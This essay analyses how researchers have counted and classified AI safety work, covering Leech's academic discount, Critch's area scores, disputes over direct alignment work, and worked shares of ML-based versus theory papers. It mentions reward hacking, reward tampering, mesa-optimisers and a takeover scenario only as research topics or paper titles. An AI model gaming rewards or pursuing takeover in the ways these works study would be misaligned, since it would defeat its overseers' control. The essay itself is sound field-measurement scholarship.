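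Rohin Shah basically agreed with Shlegeris. He accepted that EA safety was small and that capabilities, short-term safety and long-term safety overlapped, though perhaps by less than Leech thought. He would have been surprised if most of the related academic areas Leech listed mattered much for aligning AGI. He compared Leech's argument to saying that animal welfare isn't neglected because universities employ many people who study animals. Some of their research bears on which animals can suffer, but few people would count all those biologists as part of the animal welfare movement.

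Shah strongly agreed with Leech's forecast that outsiders would do more of the work in future, as long as "outsiders" included industry. He thought it plausible that companies would get involved and academia never would. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes a similar pattern in capabilities research. A university could in theory have made the breakthrough that led to GPT, since training a language model then took only a handful of graphics processors, but OpenAI made it in 2018.

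The widest range for the discount came from a commenter who signed as Vojta, presumably Vojta Kovařík, whom Leech thanks in the post. He asked how much less useful research becomes when its authors don't know that AI could be an existential risk, or are pursuing publications instead of solutions. He thought the loss might be only 10% but wouldn't have been too surprised by 98%. A 10% loss would leave 45 times as much useful work as a 98% loss. If the loss was large, he thought persuading academics to work on the problem for the right reasons would produce enormous gains, so he didn't conclude that people should ignore academia.

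Other readers doubted that a single discount could work. One expected the discount to grow over time, because as a field expands and specialises, more of its researchers move away from any particular problem outside its main interests. Early machine-learning research might therefore have helped alignment a good deal, while later research helped less per paper. Another pointed out that adding up contributions makes sense only when one kind of work can replace another. Debate might substitute for another way of supervising advanced systems, but if a safe system needs both alignment and robustness, a thousand extra robustness papers can't make up for missing alignment research.

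Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours observed that indirect work supports most of the problems his organisation considers. Counting it would make AI safety look less neglected than other problems only if AI safety received an unusually large amount of it. Leech accepted this point about ranking causes but thought the absolute amount of indirect work still mattered, because people planning safety research need to know whether thousands of others are about to join them.

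In a later assessment of his post, Leech wrote that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound." By then, he expected industry to play a bigger role in safety, as it already did in capabilities. He also thought the model could be extremely useful if somebody replaced the headcount with any measure of productivity on the real problem. The argument remained in use without such a measure, for instance in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, which applies it to academic research on transparency, robustness and safe reinforcement learning.

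Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, adapted Leech's method for 80,000 Hours and compared it with two others. All three estimated the number of technical safety staff in full-time equivalents. Estimating staff for each organisation in a database gave a mean of 196. Stephen McAleese's estimates gave 267, and Leech's method gave 580, even after Hilton adjusted the share of academic work counted as relevant to fit a narrower definition.

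The estimate from Leech's method was also less certain. Hilton's 90% range for the database count was 76 to 536, a factor of seven, while the range for Leech's method was 125 to 1,848, a factor of 15. Hilton wanted to count only people working directly on existential risk and left out indirect work, which 80,000 Hours accounts for separately when it judges how solvable a problem is. These figures describe the field a few years after GPT-3, but they show that counting even a small relevant share of a very large academic field can triple an estimate.

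### Critch's scores

Leech applied the same discount to all relevant academic work. In 2020, Critch instead scored each research area on how much new contributions to it were likely to help existential safety. He also scored each area's educational value, meaning how much a researcher worried about extinction would learn from it, and its neglect, meaning how far technical progress had fallen short of what he thought necessary. He called all the scores entirely subjective.

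| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1/10 | 4/10 | 3/10 |
| Agent foundations | 3/10 | 8/10 | 8/10 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2/10 | 6/10 | 4/10 |
| Preference learning | 1/10 | 4/10 | 1/10 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4/10 | 4/10 | 5/10 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6/10 | 7/10 | 4/10 |
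| Interpretability | 8/10 | 6/10 | 6/10 |
| Fairness | 6/10 | 5/10 | 3/10 |
| Computational social choice | 7/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 |
| Accountability | 8/10 | 3/10 | 7/10 |

Under most definitions of alignment, preference learning would rank near the top and fairness near the bottom or not at all. Critch nearly reversed that order because he scored research by its likely effects, including how companies would use it, rather than by how closely it matched the alignment problem. He agreed that preference learning helps with alignment, but he expected companies to use it mostly to model consumers just well enough to sell them products and show them advertisements they would click on.

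He saw two ways alignment itself could help humanity survive, and distrusted both. First, it could serve as a metaphor for making AI's worldwide effects compatible with human existence, but the metaphor obscures the interactions among many people and systems, where he expected the hardest risks to arise. Second, somebody could use an aligned and very powerful system to make the world safer, which he thought amounted to trying to take over the world.

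This concern with interactions also explains the order of the table, which runs from areas that can ignore people to areas that involve many people and many AI systems. The helpfulness scores mostly rise in that order. Computational social choice, the study of algorithms for making group decisions, scores 7/10 because Critch thought society would need such algorithms once companies were widely selling powerful aligned systems.

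Out-of-distribution robustness, which deals with distributional shift, scored 1/10 because companies already had strong commercial reasons to work on it and would use the results to release products faster. He listed only one recent paper in this category as highly valuable for safety, and admitted that it wasn't really about the area. That paper, by Thomas Dietterich, was about robust human organisations.

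Critch valued agent foundations mainly for what it could teach. To be even 55% sure that a million repetitions of an operation, such as delegating a task to an AI system, will all avoid disaster, people must be about 99.99994% sure of each one. He thought agent foundations did the best job of questioning the assumptions behind such confidence. But a better understanding of decisions could also help advertisers manipulate people, so he gave the area only 3/10 for helpfulness. He estimated that MIRI accounted for about half of the world's progress in the area.

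Papers that nearly everyone would call alignment research can get very different scores. Critch listed the backflip paper under preference learning, which scored 1/10, and the paper on the game between a person and a robot under human–robot interaction, which scored 6/10. He scored areas rather than individual papers, so he didn't necessarily think the second paper was six times as valuable as the first. But anyone who used his scores as weights would have to count it as six times as valuable, or else score every paper separately.

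Weighting papers by these scores changes the mix of topics within machine learning more than it changes machine learning's total share. Suppose a collection contains ten papers on agent foundations, which count as theory, and ten each on preference learning, out-of-distribution robustness, interpretability and fairness, which count as machine learning. Machine learning makes up 80% of the papers and 84% of the total weighted by helpfulness. Interpretability and fairness make up 74% of that weighted total, and preference learning and robustness make up 11%, although each pair accounts for 40% of the papers. If the papers are weighted by educational value instead, machine learning's share is 70%.

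Critch expected disagreement when he posted the scores on the Alignment Forum. He apologised to anyone who believed that preference learning would reduce existential risk, and he invited debate. He compared his worry to one he had felt in 2011, when a talk by the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng convinced him that deep learning would probably take off and create a need for alignment research. He now thought alignment would take off too, and create a need for research on coexistence among many people and many AI systems.

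In the discussion of his post, Leech cites Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, who, like Critch, thought that alignment research makes AI systems more usable. Nobody can sell a cleaning robot that rips open the sofa to find dust, so companies have to make some progress on alignment before they can deploy a cleaning robot. Garfinkel saw this as good news, because it gives companies a huge incentive to do the research and holds back capabilities until they have done it. Critch saw the faster deployment that follows as a reason for a low score. Leech warned that techniques good enough for weak systems might lead to stronger systems for which they aren't good enough.

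Another commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* gave a reason to doubt the high score for interpretability. The commenter, who worked on bringing AI models into hospital radiology departments, thought that more than 90% of research on explaining AI systems had very little value for understanding how they work, and therefore no relevance to existential safety. The commenter's main exception was the circuits work by Olah and colleagues. Critch's argument about accountability doesn't fully answer this objection, because a regulator can't hold a company to an explanation that doesn't describe its model. If the commenter was right, a score of 8/10 would fit a small part of the area and be far too high for the rest.

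One commenter raised a further objection to Leech that came close to Critch's own method, asking which research advances safety more than it advances capabilities. To the commenter, nearly all EA safety work seemed to do so, while most mainstream AI research seemed neutral or tilted towards capabilities. Leech's discount can reduce a contribution to zero but can't make it negative, whereas on the commenter's view some of the academic work in Leech's total might need to be subtracted.

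### The dispute over direct work in 2026

By 2026 far more people were working on AI safety, but they still disagreed about whose work to count in full. Two people who don't work on alignment wrote *PSA* after meeting someone who assumed that a large fraction of the safety community was trying to align superintelligent AI directly. Its list of those doing so includes the Alignment Research Center (ARC), "probably" a newly announced group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered academics and independent researchers. It treats most other work as indirect, including evaluations of dangerous capabilities, policy, and methods for controlling AI systems that may be misaligned.

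They later called their original title unnecessarily provocative and said they weren't confident about where to draw the line. They also accepted that much of the indirect work was ultimately meant to produce aligned superintelligent AI. They claimed only that few people did work that indisputably attacked the problem directly. A count on that basis excludes any work whose directness is disputed, so it is a poor measure of how much useful work there was.

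One respondent estimated that a few hundred people were doing direct alignment work, including research on supervising systems that are hard for people to judge, on how models generalise from their training, and on interpretability. The respondent thought that methods meant to work at any level of capability deserved more investment, and considered ARC's work some of the most promising, but thought it stretched the definition to exclude gradual improvements because they might someday stop working.

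The commenter who had asked why *PSA* counted ARC's speculative interpretability but not current interpretability suspected more broadly that *PSA* treated any contact with current frontier models as disqualifying. Someone else tried to reconstruct the reasoning, though they weren't sure how much of it to believe. They suggested that what works on current systems may reveal little about superintelligent ones, and that people trying to align current systems will be drawn to methods that depend on those systems being weak.

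The rule also didn't clearly fit its own examples. The list included some of Google DeepMind's research on debate, but another commenter argued that debate clearly can't scale indefinitely and only provides a way to generate training rewards. On this view, debate would need another technique, or some doubtful assumptions, to produce an aligned system. If debate counts anyway, it is hard to see why other methods for training current models shouldn't.

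Part of the confusion came from the fact that "aligning superintelligence" can mean two things. One commenter distinguished finding techniques that would work for AI of any capability from finding techniques that would work for the earliest superintelligent systems. The second task might be much easier, and might be enough if those systems then had time to work out how to align their successors. It is much more reasonable to count research on current models as direct work on the second task than on the first.

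For the years before GPT-3, the stricter standard would probably include much of agent foundations and exclude the backflip paper and Safety Gym. The reply's standard would include the backflip paper and probably the circuits work, since both belong to lines of research named in the reply. Someone could also give such papers half weight, but would need a reason to choose a half over a tenth.

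## How each boundary changes the answer, with worked numbers

Whether to count a borderline paper in full, in part or not at all matters only if there are enough such papers to change the result. Some simple algebra shows how many it takes. Let F be the number of theory papers in a collection, M the number of ML-based alignment papers that everyone accepts, and B the number of machine-learning papers from the borderline areas. If a reviewer leaves the borderline papers out, machine learning's share is

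M / (F + M).

If the reviewer includes them, it is

(M + B) / (F + M + B).

Including them raises machine learning's share whenever the collection contains any theory, but that doesn't always change the answer. Two people can reach opposite conclusions from the same collection only if M < F, so that machine learning is a minority without them, and M + B > F, so that it is a majority with them.

An invented collection has 40 theory papers (F), 30 machine learning papers (M) and 60 machine learning papers from the borderline areas (B). Machine learning makes up 30 of 70 papers, or 43%, without the borderline areas, and 90 of 130, or 69%, with them. Theory leads by ten papers without them, so adding eleven borderline papers would be enough to give machine learning a majority.

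If each borderline paper counts as a fraction w of a paper, machine learning's share exceeds half when w is greater than (F − M)/B, which is one sixth here. The share is 47% when w is 0.1 and 60% when w is 0.5.

### Why prosaic alignment shrinks as machine learning grows

Including the borderline papers also lowers the share of the 30 accepted papers, from 43% of the collection to 23% (30 of 130). If all 30 are prosaic alignment, such as experiments on learning from human feedback, then the same 130 papers support both the claim that machine learning was more than two thirds of the field and the claim that prosaic alignment was less than a quarter of it.

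The contrast increases with B. With 4,000 borderline papers, roughly the number of safety articles that ETO's figures imply for 2019, machine learning would make up 99% of the collection and prosaic alignment 0.7%. Someone who remembers how few people worked on human feedback and someone who points to the many robustness papers may agree on the facts and differ only in which papers they count.

The ratio of theory to accepted machine-learning papers is four to three regardless of B, so a comparison of MIRI's kind of work with Christiano's can ignore the borderline areas. If reviewers publish F, M and B separately, readers can calculate whichever figure they need.

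Theory, like machine learning, includes work whose status as alignment research is disputed, but the formula allows for this only in machine learning. Three of Critch's nine examples of valuable work in agent foundations come from the groups of two academic game theorists, Joseph Halpern at Cornell and Vincent Conitzer at Duke. Two are about "translucent" players, who expect that others may detect a change of strategy and respond to it. The third is about players who take turns giving up some of their options, as countries do when they disarm. Game theorists had reasons to study these questions that were unrelated to TAI.

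A reviewer who admits certificates for image classifiers because they might prove useful should apply the same rule to game theory. If that added 60 theory papers to the invented collection, machine learning would make up 90 of 190, or 47%, close to its 43% share when the reviewer admitted no borderline work. The real numbers of borderline papers in the two areas may be very unequal, though. Robustness and interpretability had thousands of papers, and it isn't clear that game theorists and decision theorists wrote nearly as many that would qualify.

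### What counts as ML-based

Up to now, every paper has had a settled place in F or M. In practice, some theory papers are about systems that learn, and reviewers can reasonably put them on either side. Moving T such papers from theory to machine learning leaves the total unchanged, so without the borderline areas the share becomes

(M + T) / (F + M).

Each paper moved from theory to machine learning cuts theory's lead by two, because theory loses one paper and machine learning gains one. In the invented collection, moving six papers is enough to give machine learning a majority, with 36 of 70 (51%). If 15 of the 40 theory papers are about learning systems, moving them raises machine learning's share to 64% before any borderline papers are added and 81% afterwards.

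MIRI's machine-learning agenda of 2016 is the best-known case of this kind. MIRI (2016) announced the programme in May and planned for three researchers, half the team, to spend most of their time on it for at least a year. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which introduced the finished agenda in July, also gives the share of the team as about half, and MIRI (2016) repeated the plan in an August strategy update.

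All three announcements describe intentions. In 2020 Leech cited the figure as a fact about MIRI's research since 2016, and readers corrected him. One had heard that MIRI never did much work on the agenda because the key researchers left. A MIRI staff member agreed, adding that researchers still looked at the problems sometimes but mostly hadn't found them tractable enough to focus on. About a year after the agenda came out, its lead researcher had already reported slow progress and working mostly on other things, including logical uncertainty, which made the official story "somewhat misleading".

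MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* fits this account. MIRI classed most research on the agenda as either error tolerance or value specification. It had predicted 2016 progress of 3 out of 5 for both, but rated actual progress at 1 for error tolerance and 2 for value specification. It gave a 5 to logical uncertainty, together with a related problem from agent foundations. The ratings reflect the largest result in each category rather than the hours spent, so the low ratings alone could mean that three people worked hard without getting results. Combined with the lead researcher's account, they make it unlikely that the agenda took up half of MIRI's research.

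A mistake of this size could change the answer for a small field. In a hypothetical field of six MIRI researchers and four experimenters elsewhere, machine learning's share of the researchers is 40% if all six count as theorists. If a reviewer takes the announcements at face value and reclassifies three of the six as machine learning researchers, the share rises to 70%.

It is also unclear whether research on the agenda was ML-based at all. One of the agenda's eight problems is how a system can notice that its training data leave a question open. MIRI's example is a cooking robot that finds too little food in the fridge and has to decide whether to cook the cat. A robot that recognised the ambiguity would stop and ask someone. Another problem is how to give a system conservative concepts, so that the robot would assume that doubtful things aren't food. People can work on both problems without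 training anything. The lead researcher preferred theory to experiments but found that the problems didn't suit pure theory, because it was often unclear what mathematical statement a solution should prove.

Sorting papers by topic doesn't help much. MIRI published a chart matching problems in the new agenda with those in its agent foundations agenda and in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One row links "realistic world-models" from agent foundations, "generalizable environmental goals" from the new agenda and "avoiding reward hacking" from *Concrete Problems*. All three concern how to make a system pursue a goal in the world instead of a high score or favorable sensor readings. A reviewer who knew only that a paper was about this problem couldn't tell whether to call it theory or machine learning.

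Leech had also supposed that MIRI adopted the agenda in case advanced AI turned out to be prosaic, but the staff member rejected this. According to the staff member, the agenda assumed that advanced AI might descend from current methods, or that studying machine learning could improve people's understanding of alignment. It didn't assume that anyone could align AI built with current methods without first gaining deep new insights into intelligence.

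However, someone who answered readers' questions about MIRI's plans had earlier described the agenda as a response to a pessimistic scenario in which little time is left and AI systems are not much more principled than modern deep learning. In that scenario the AI is prosaic, even if the ideas needed to align it aren't. Christiano introduced the term in November 2016, four months after the agenda came out, so the agenda itself could hardly settle whether it counted as prosaic. A reviewer could reasonably call it prosaic if they classify research by the kind of AI it is meant for, but not if they also require confidence in current methods.

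*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), the paper on mesa-optimisers that Leech thought so significant, presents the same difficulty for a single work. Critch, who had co-written MIRI's machine-learning agenda, lists it as an example of agent foundations, which he defines as work on fundamental definitions and theorems about agency. The paper fits that definition fairly well, because it mostly introduces and analyses concepts and reports no experiments. MIRI researchers had also studied a related theoretical problem in 2017, namely how an idealised prediction method could produce misaligned subagents.

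But according to its title, the paper is about machine learning. Larks also tagged it "Agent Foundations" and described a mesa-optimiser as a sub-agent of an optimiser. A reader objected that a mesa-optimiser is "just a trained model implementing a search algorithm", not a subagent, a description that makes the paper sound like a study of neural networks rather than agents.

Assistance games are harder still. The term covers games like the one between a person and a robot in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Both players choose their actions to maximise

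E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, hₜ, rₜ; θ)].

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, hₜ and rₜ are the person's and the robot's actions, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward R depends on the person's preferences, θ, which the robot must infer, so learning is central to the game. But the paper's main results are proofs about the best way to play, and they would hold whether the robot ran a neural network or computed every probability exactly.

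A reviewer would count most of this work as theory if the test requires a trained system, but as machine learning if the result only has to concern learning. The looser test would also admit logical induction, one of MIRI's best-known results and a central piece of agent foundations, because it is an algorithm that gradually learns how much to believe mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. If logical induction counts as ML-based, little remains in F and machine learning's share approaches 100% by definition. A workable version of the looser test would cover only theory about the kinds of system that people train, or about proposals for training them.

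### Forum posts and unpublished research

Most work on foundations appeared on the Alignment Forum, so counting posts also changes the answer. Suppose the invented field also produced 60 posts, all theory. Counting them raises F from 40 to 100. Machine learning's share then falls from 69% to 47% if the borderline areas are included, and from 43% to 23% if they are not. These two choices about what to include therefore give four different shares for the same small field, ranging from 23% to 69%.

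The 47% depends on all 60 posts being theory. If just five are about machine learning, the two sides have 95 each. If 20 are, machine learning has 110 of 190, or 58%. Christiano published much of his thinking about prosaic alignment in posts, so a reviewer would have to read the posts before assigning them to F.

We can run a similar test on the published totals from Riedel and Deibel's bibliography, which lists 92 traditional technical papers for 2019 and 82 for 2020, or 125 and 161 items with web content included. They didn't report how many were based on machine learning (ML). Suppose that 70% of the traditional papers were ML-based in both years and that none of the web items were. The ML share of all items would then be 52% in 2019 and 36% in 2020. ML work would appear to lose its majority within a year, even though its share of traditional papers hadn't changed. If 70% of the web items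 were also ML-based, the overall share would stay at 70%.

"Web content" also covers more than forum posts, including wikis and press releases. Of the 358 web items Riedel counted in the database, 106 came from the Alignment Forum, 38 from LessWrong and 17 from the Effective Altruism Forum, leaving 197, more than half, from elsewhere. Riedel suggested that numbers of comments and upvotes could help identify notable posts, since Google Scholar doesn't count citations to them. That would be practical, but it would favour whatever forum readers liked to discuss.

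Posts and papers aren't always separate pieces of research. *Risks from Learned Optimization* appeared both as a paper and as a series of five forum posts, so a reviewer who counts every item counts the same argument six times. Some people classify it as theory and others as machine learning, so all six entries may move from one category to the other depending on who classifies them.

Unpublished research adds uncertainty that closer reading of the published work can't remove. MIRI began keeping more of its work private well before its general policy of November 2018. In 2017 it planned to explore new directions without publishing anything on them until late that year at the earliest, and it expected fewer new public results than in the previous two years. The missing work may not all have been theory, because MIRI was also hiring software engineers to build and test safety ideas related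 to machine learning. If the invented field of 190 papers and posts had another 20 unpublished results, machine learning's share could be between 43% and 52%, depending on how many of the 20 were machine learning.

### Eleven works from 2019

The rules can be tested on Larks's 2019 review, which describes 18 works under research by MIRI, CHAI, DeepMind and OpenAI, excluding those led by another organisation. Seven are forecasts, overviews or pieces on policy and strategy: Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Ngo's list of research topics for people outside AI, and all four of OpenAI's entries. The other eleven are technical.

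Five of the eleven come from CHAI. They include tests of whether a system can learn someone's preferences and biases together, and of whether an agent cooperates better with people if it has trained with a model of human play instead of copies of itself. Three of DeepMind's four use causal influence diagrams, which show what an agent can observe and affect, to work out what the agent has an incentive to do. The fourth gives a method for finding situations in which an agent fails catastrophically, using earlier versions of the agent to find them efficiently. MIRI's two are the paper on learned optimisation and Kosoy's proof about avoiding irreversible mistakes.

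In the table, "experiment" means the researchers trained or tested a learning system. "Theory about learning" means work that has no such experiment but analyses systems that people train or proposals for training them.

| Work | Organisation | Larks's tag | Borderline area | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Risks from Learned Optimization* | MIRI | Agent Foundations | None | Theory about learning |
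| *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* | MIRI | ML_safety | Safe exploration (doubtful) | Theory about learning |
| *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* | CHAI | CIRL | None | Experiment |
| *Conservative Agency* | CHAI | ML_safety | None | Experiment |
| *On the Utility of Learning about Humans* | CHAI | CIRL | None | Experiment |
| *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* | CHAI | CIRL | None | Experiment (doubtful) |
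| *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* | CHAI | CIRL | None | Experiment |
| *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* | DeepMind | RL | None | Theory about learning (doubtful) |
| *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks* | DeepMind | AI_Theory | None | Theory about learning (doubtful) |
| *Understanding Agent Incentives* | DeepMind | AI_Theory | None | Other theory (doubtful) |
| *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* | DeepMind | ML_safety | Adversarial robustness (doubtful) | Experiment |

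The next table applies three rules to these works. The last column gives the lowest and highest possible shares, depending on how the doubtful cases are decided.

| Rule | ML-based works | All works | ML share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline areas out; only experiments are ML-based | 5 | 9 | 56% | 40–70% |
| Borderline areas in; only experiments are ML-based | 6 | 11 | 55% | 45–64% |
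| Borderline areas in; theory about learning is ML-based too | 10 | 11 | 91% | 82–100% |

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, which studies an assistance game where the person is still learning what they like, is hard to classify because it combines proofs with small experiments. Under the rule that admits borderline areas and requires experiments, counting it as theory would lower machine learning's share from 55% to 45%. *Reward Tampering* is mainly an analysis with diagrams, but it includes a toy example in a small simulated world. Counting that example as an experiment would raise the share from 55% to 64%.

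Kosoy's proof and DeepMind's search for catastrophic failures are doubtful cases for another reason. Their methods belong to safe exploration and adversarial robustness, respectively, but few people would deny that both address alignment. A reviewer who excludes those borderline areas could still accept either one. Accepting only the proof gives 50%, and accepting only the search gives 60%.

The remaining doubts affect only the rule that counts theory about learning as machine learning. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks* uses diagrams to compare proposals such as debate and reinforcement learning, so it is at least partly about ways of training AI. *Understanding Agent Incentives* applies similar diagrams to any agent that makes a single decision. The machine learning share is 82% if neither paper counts and 100% if both do.

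Admitting the borderline areas makes almost no difference to the share for this list, but changing the definition of "ML-based" raises it from 55% to 91%. This is partly because the list has only two borderline works, one of which is a proof. Larks gave little space to ordinary robustness research, so the list already left out most of B before anyone applied a rule. Riedel and Deibel's database contained much more of DeepMind's robustness work, so the same rules would probably produce shares that differ more there.

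If Larks's tags are taken at face value and "ML_safety", "CIRL" and "RL" are grouped as machine learning, eight of the eleven works, or 73%, count as machine learning. This grouping splits DeepMind's three papers on influence diagrams between machine learning and theory.

There are so few works that each accounts for about nine percentage points, so omissions matter. Under the rule that admits borderline areas and counts only experiments, including Safety Gym, which Larks left out, would raise the share from 55% to 58%. Instead adding the three technical works that Larks lists for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, two of which report experiments, would raise it to 57%.

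MIRI's share is the least reliable part of the list, because the list omits MIRI's unpublished research and most of its forum posts. Adding six MIRI theory papers would lower machine learning's share from 55% to 35% if theory about learning is excluded. If that theory counts as machine learning, machine learning would still have a 59% majority, even if none of the six papers were about learning.
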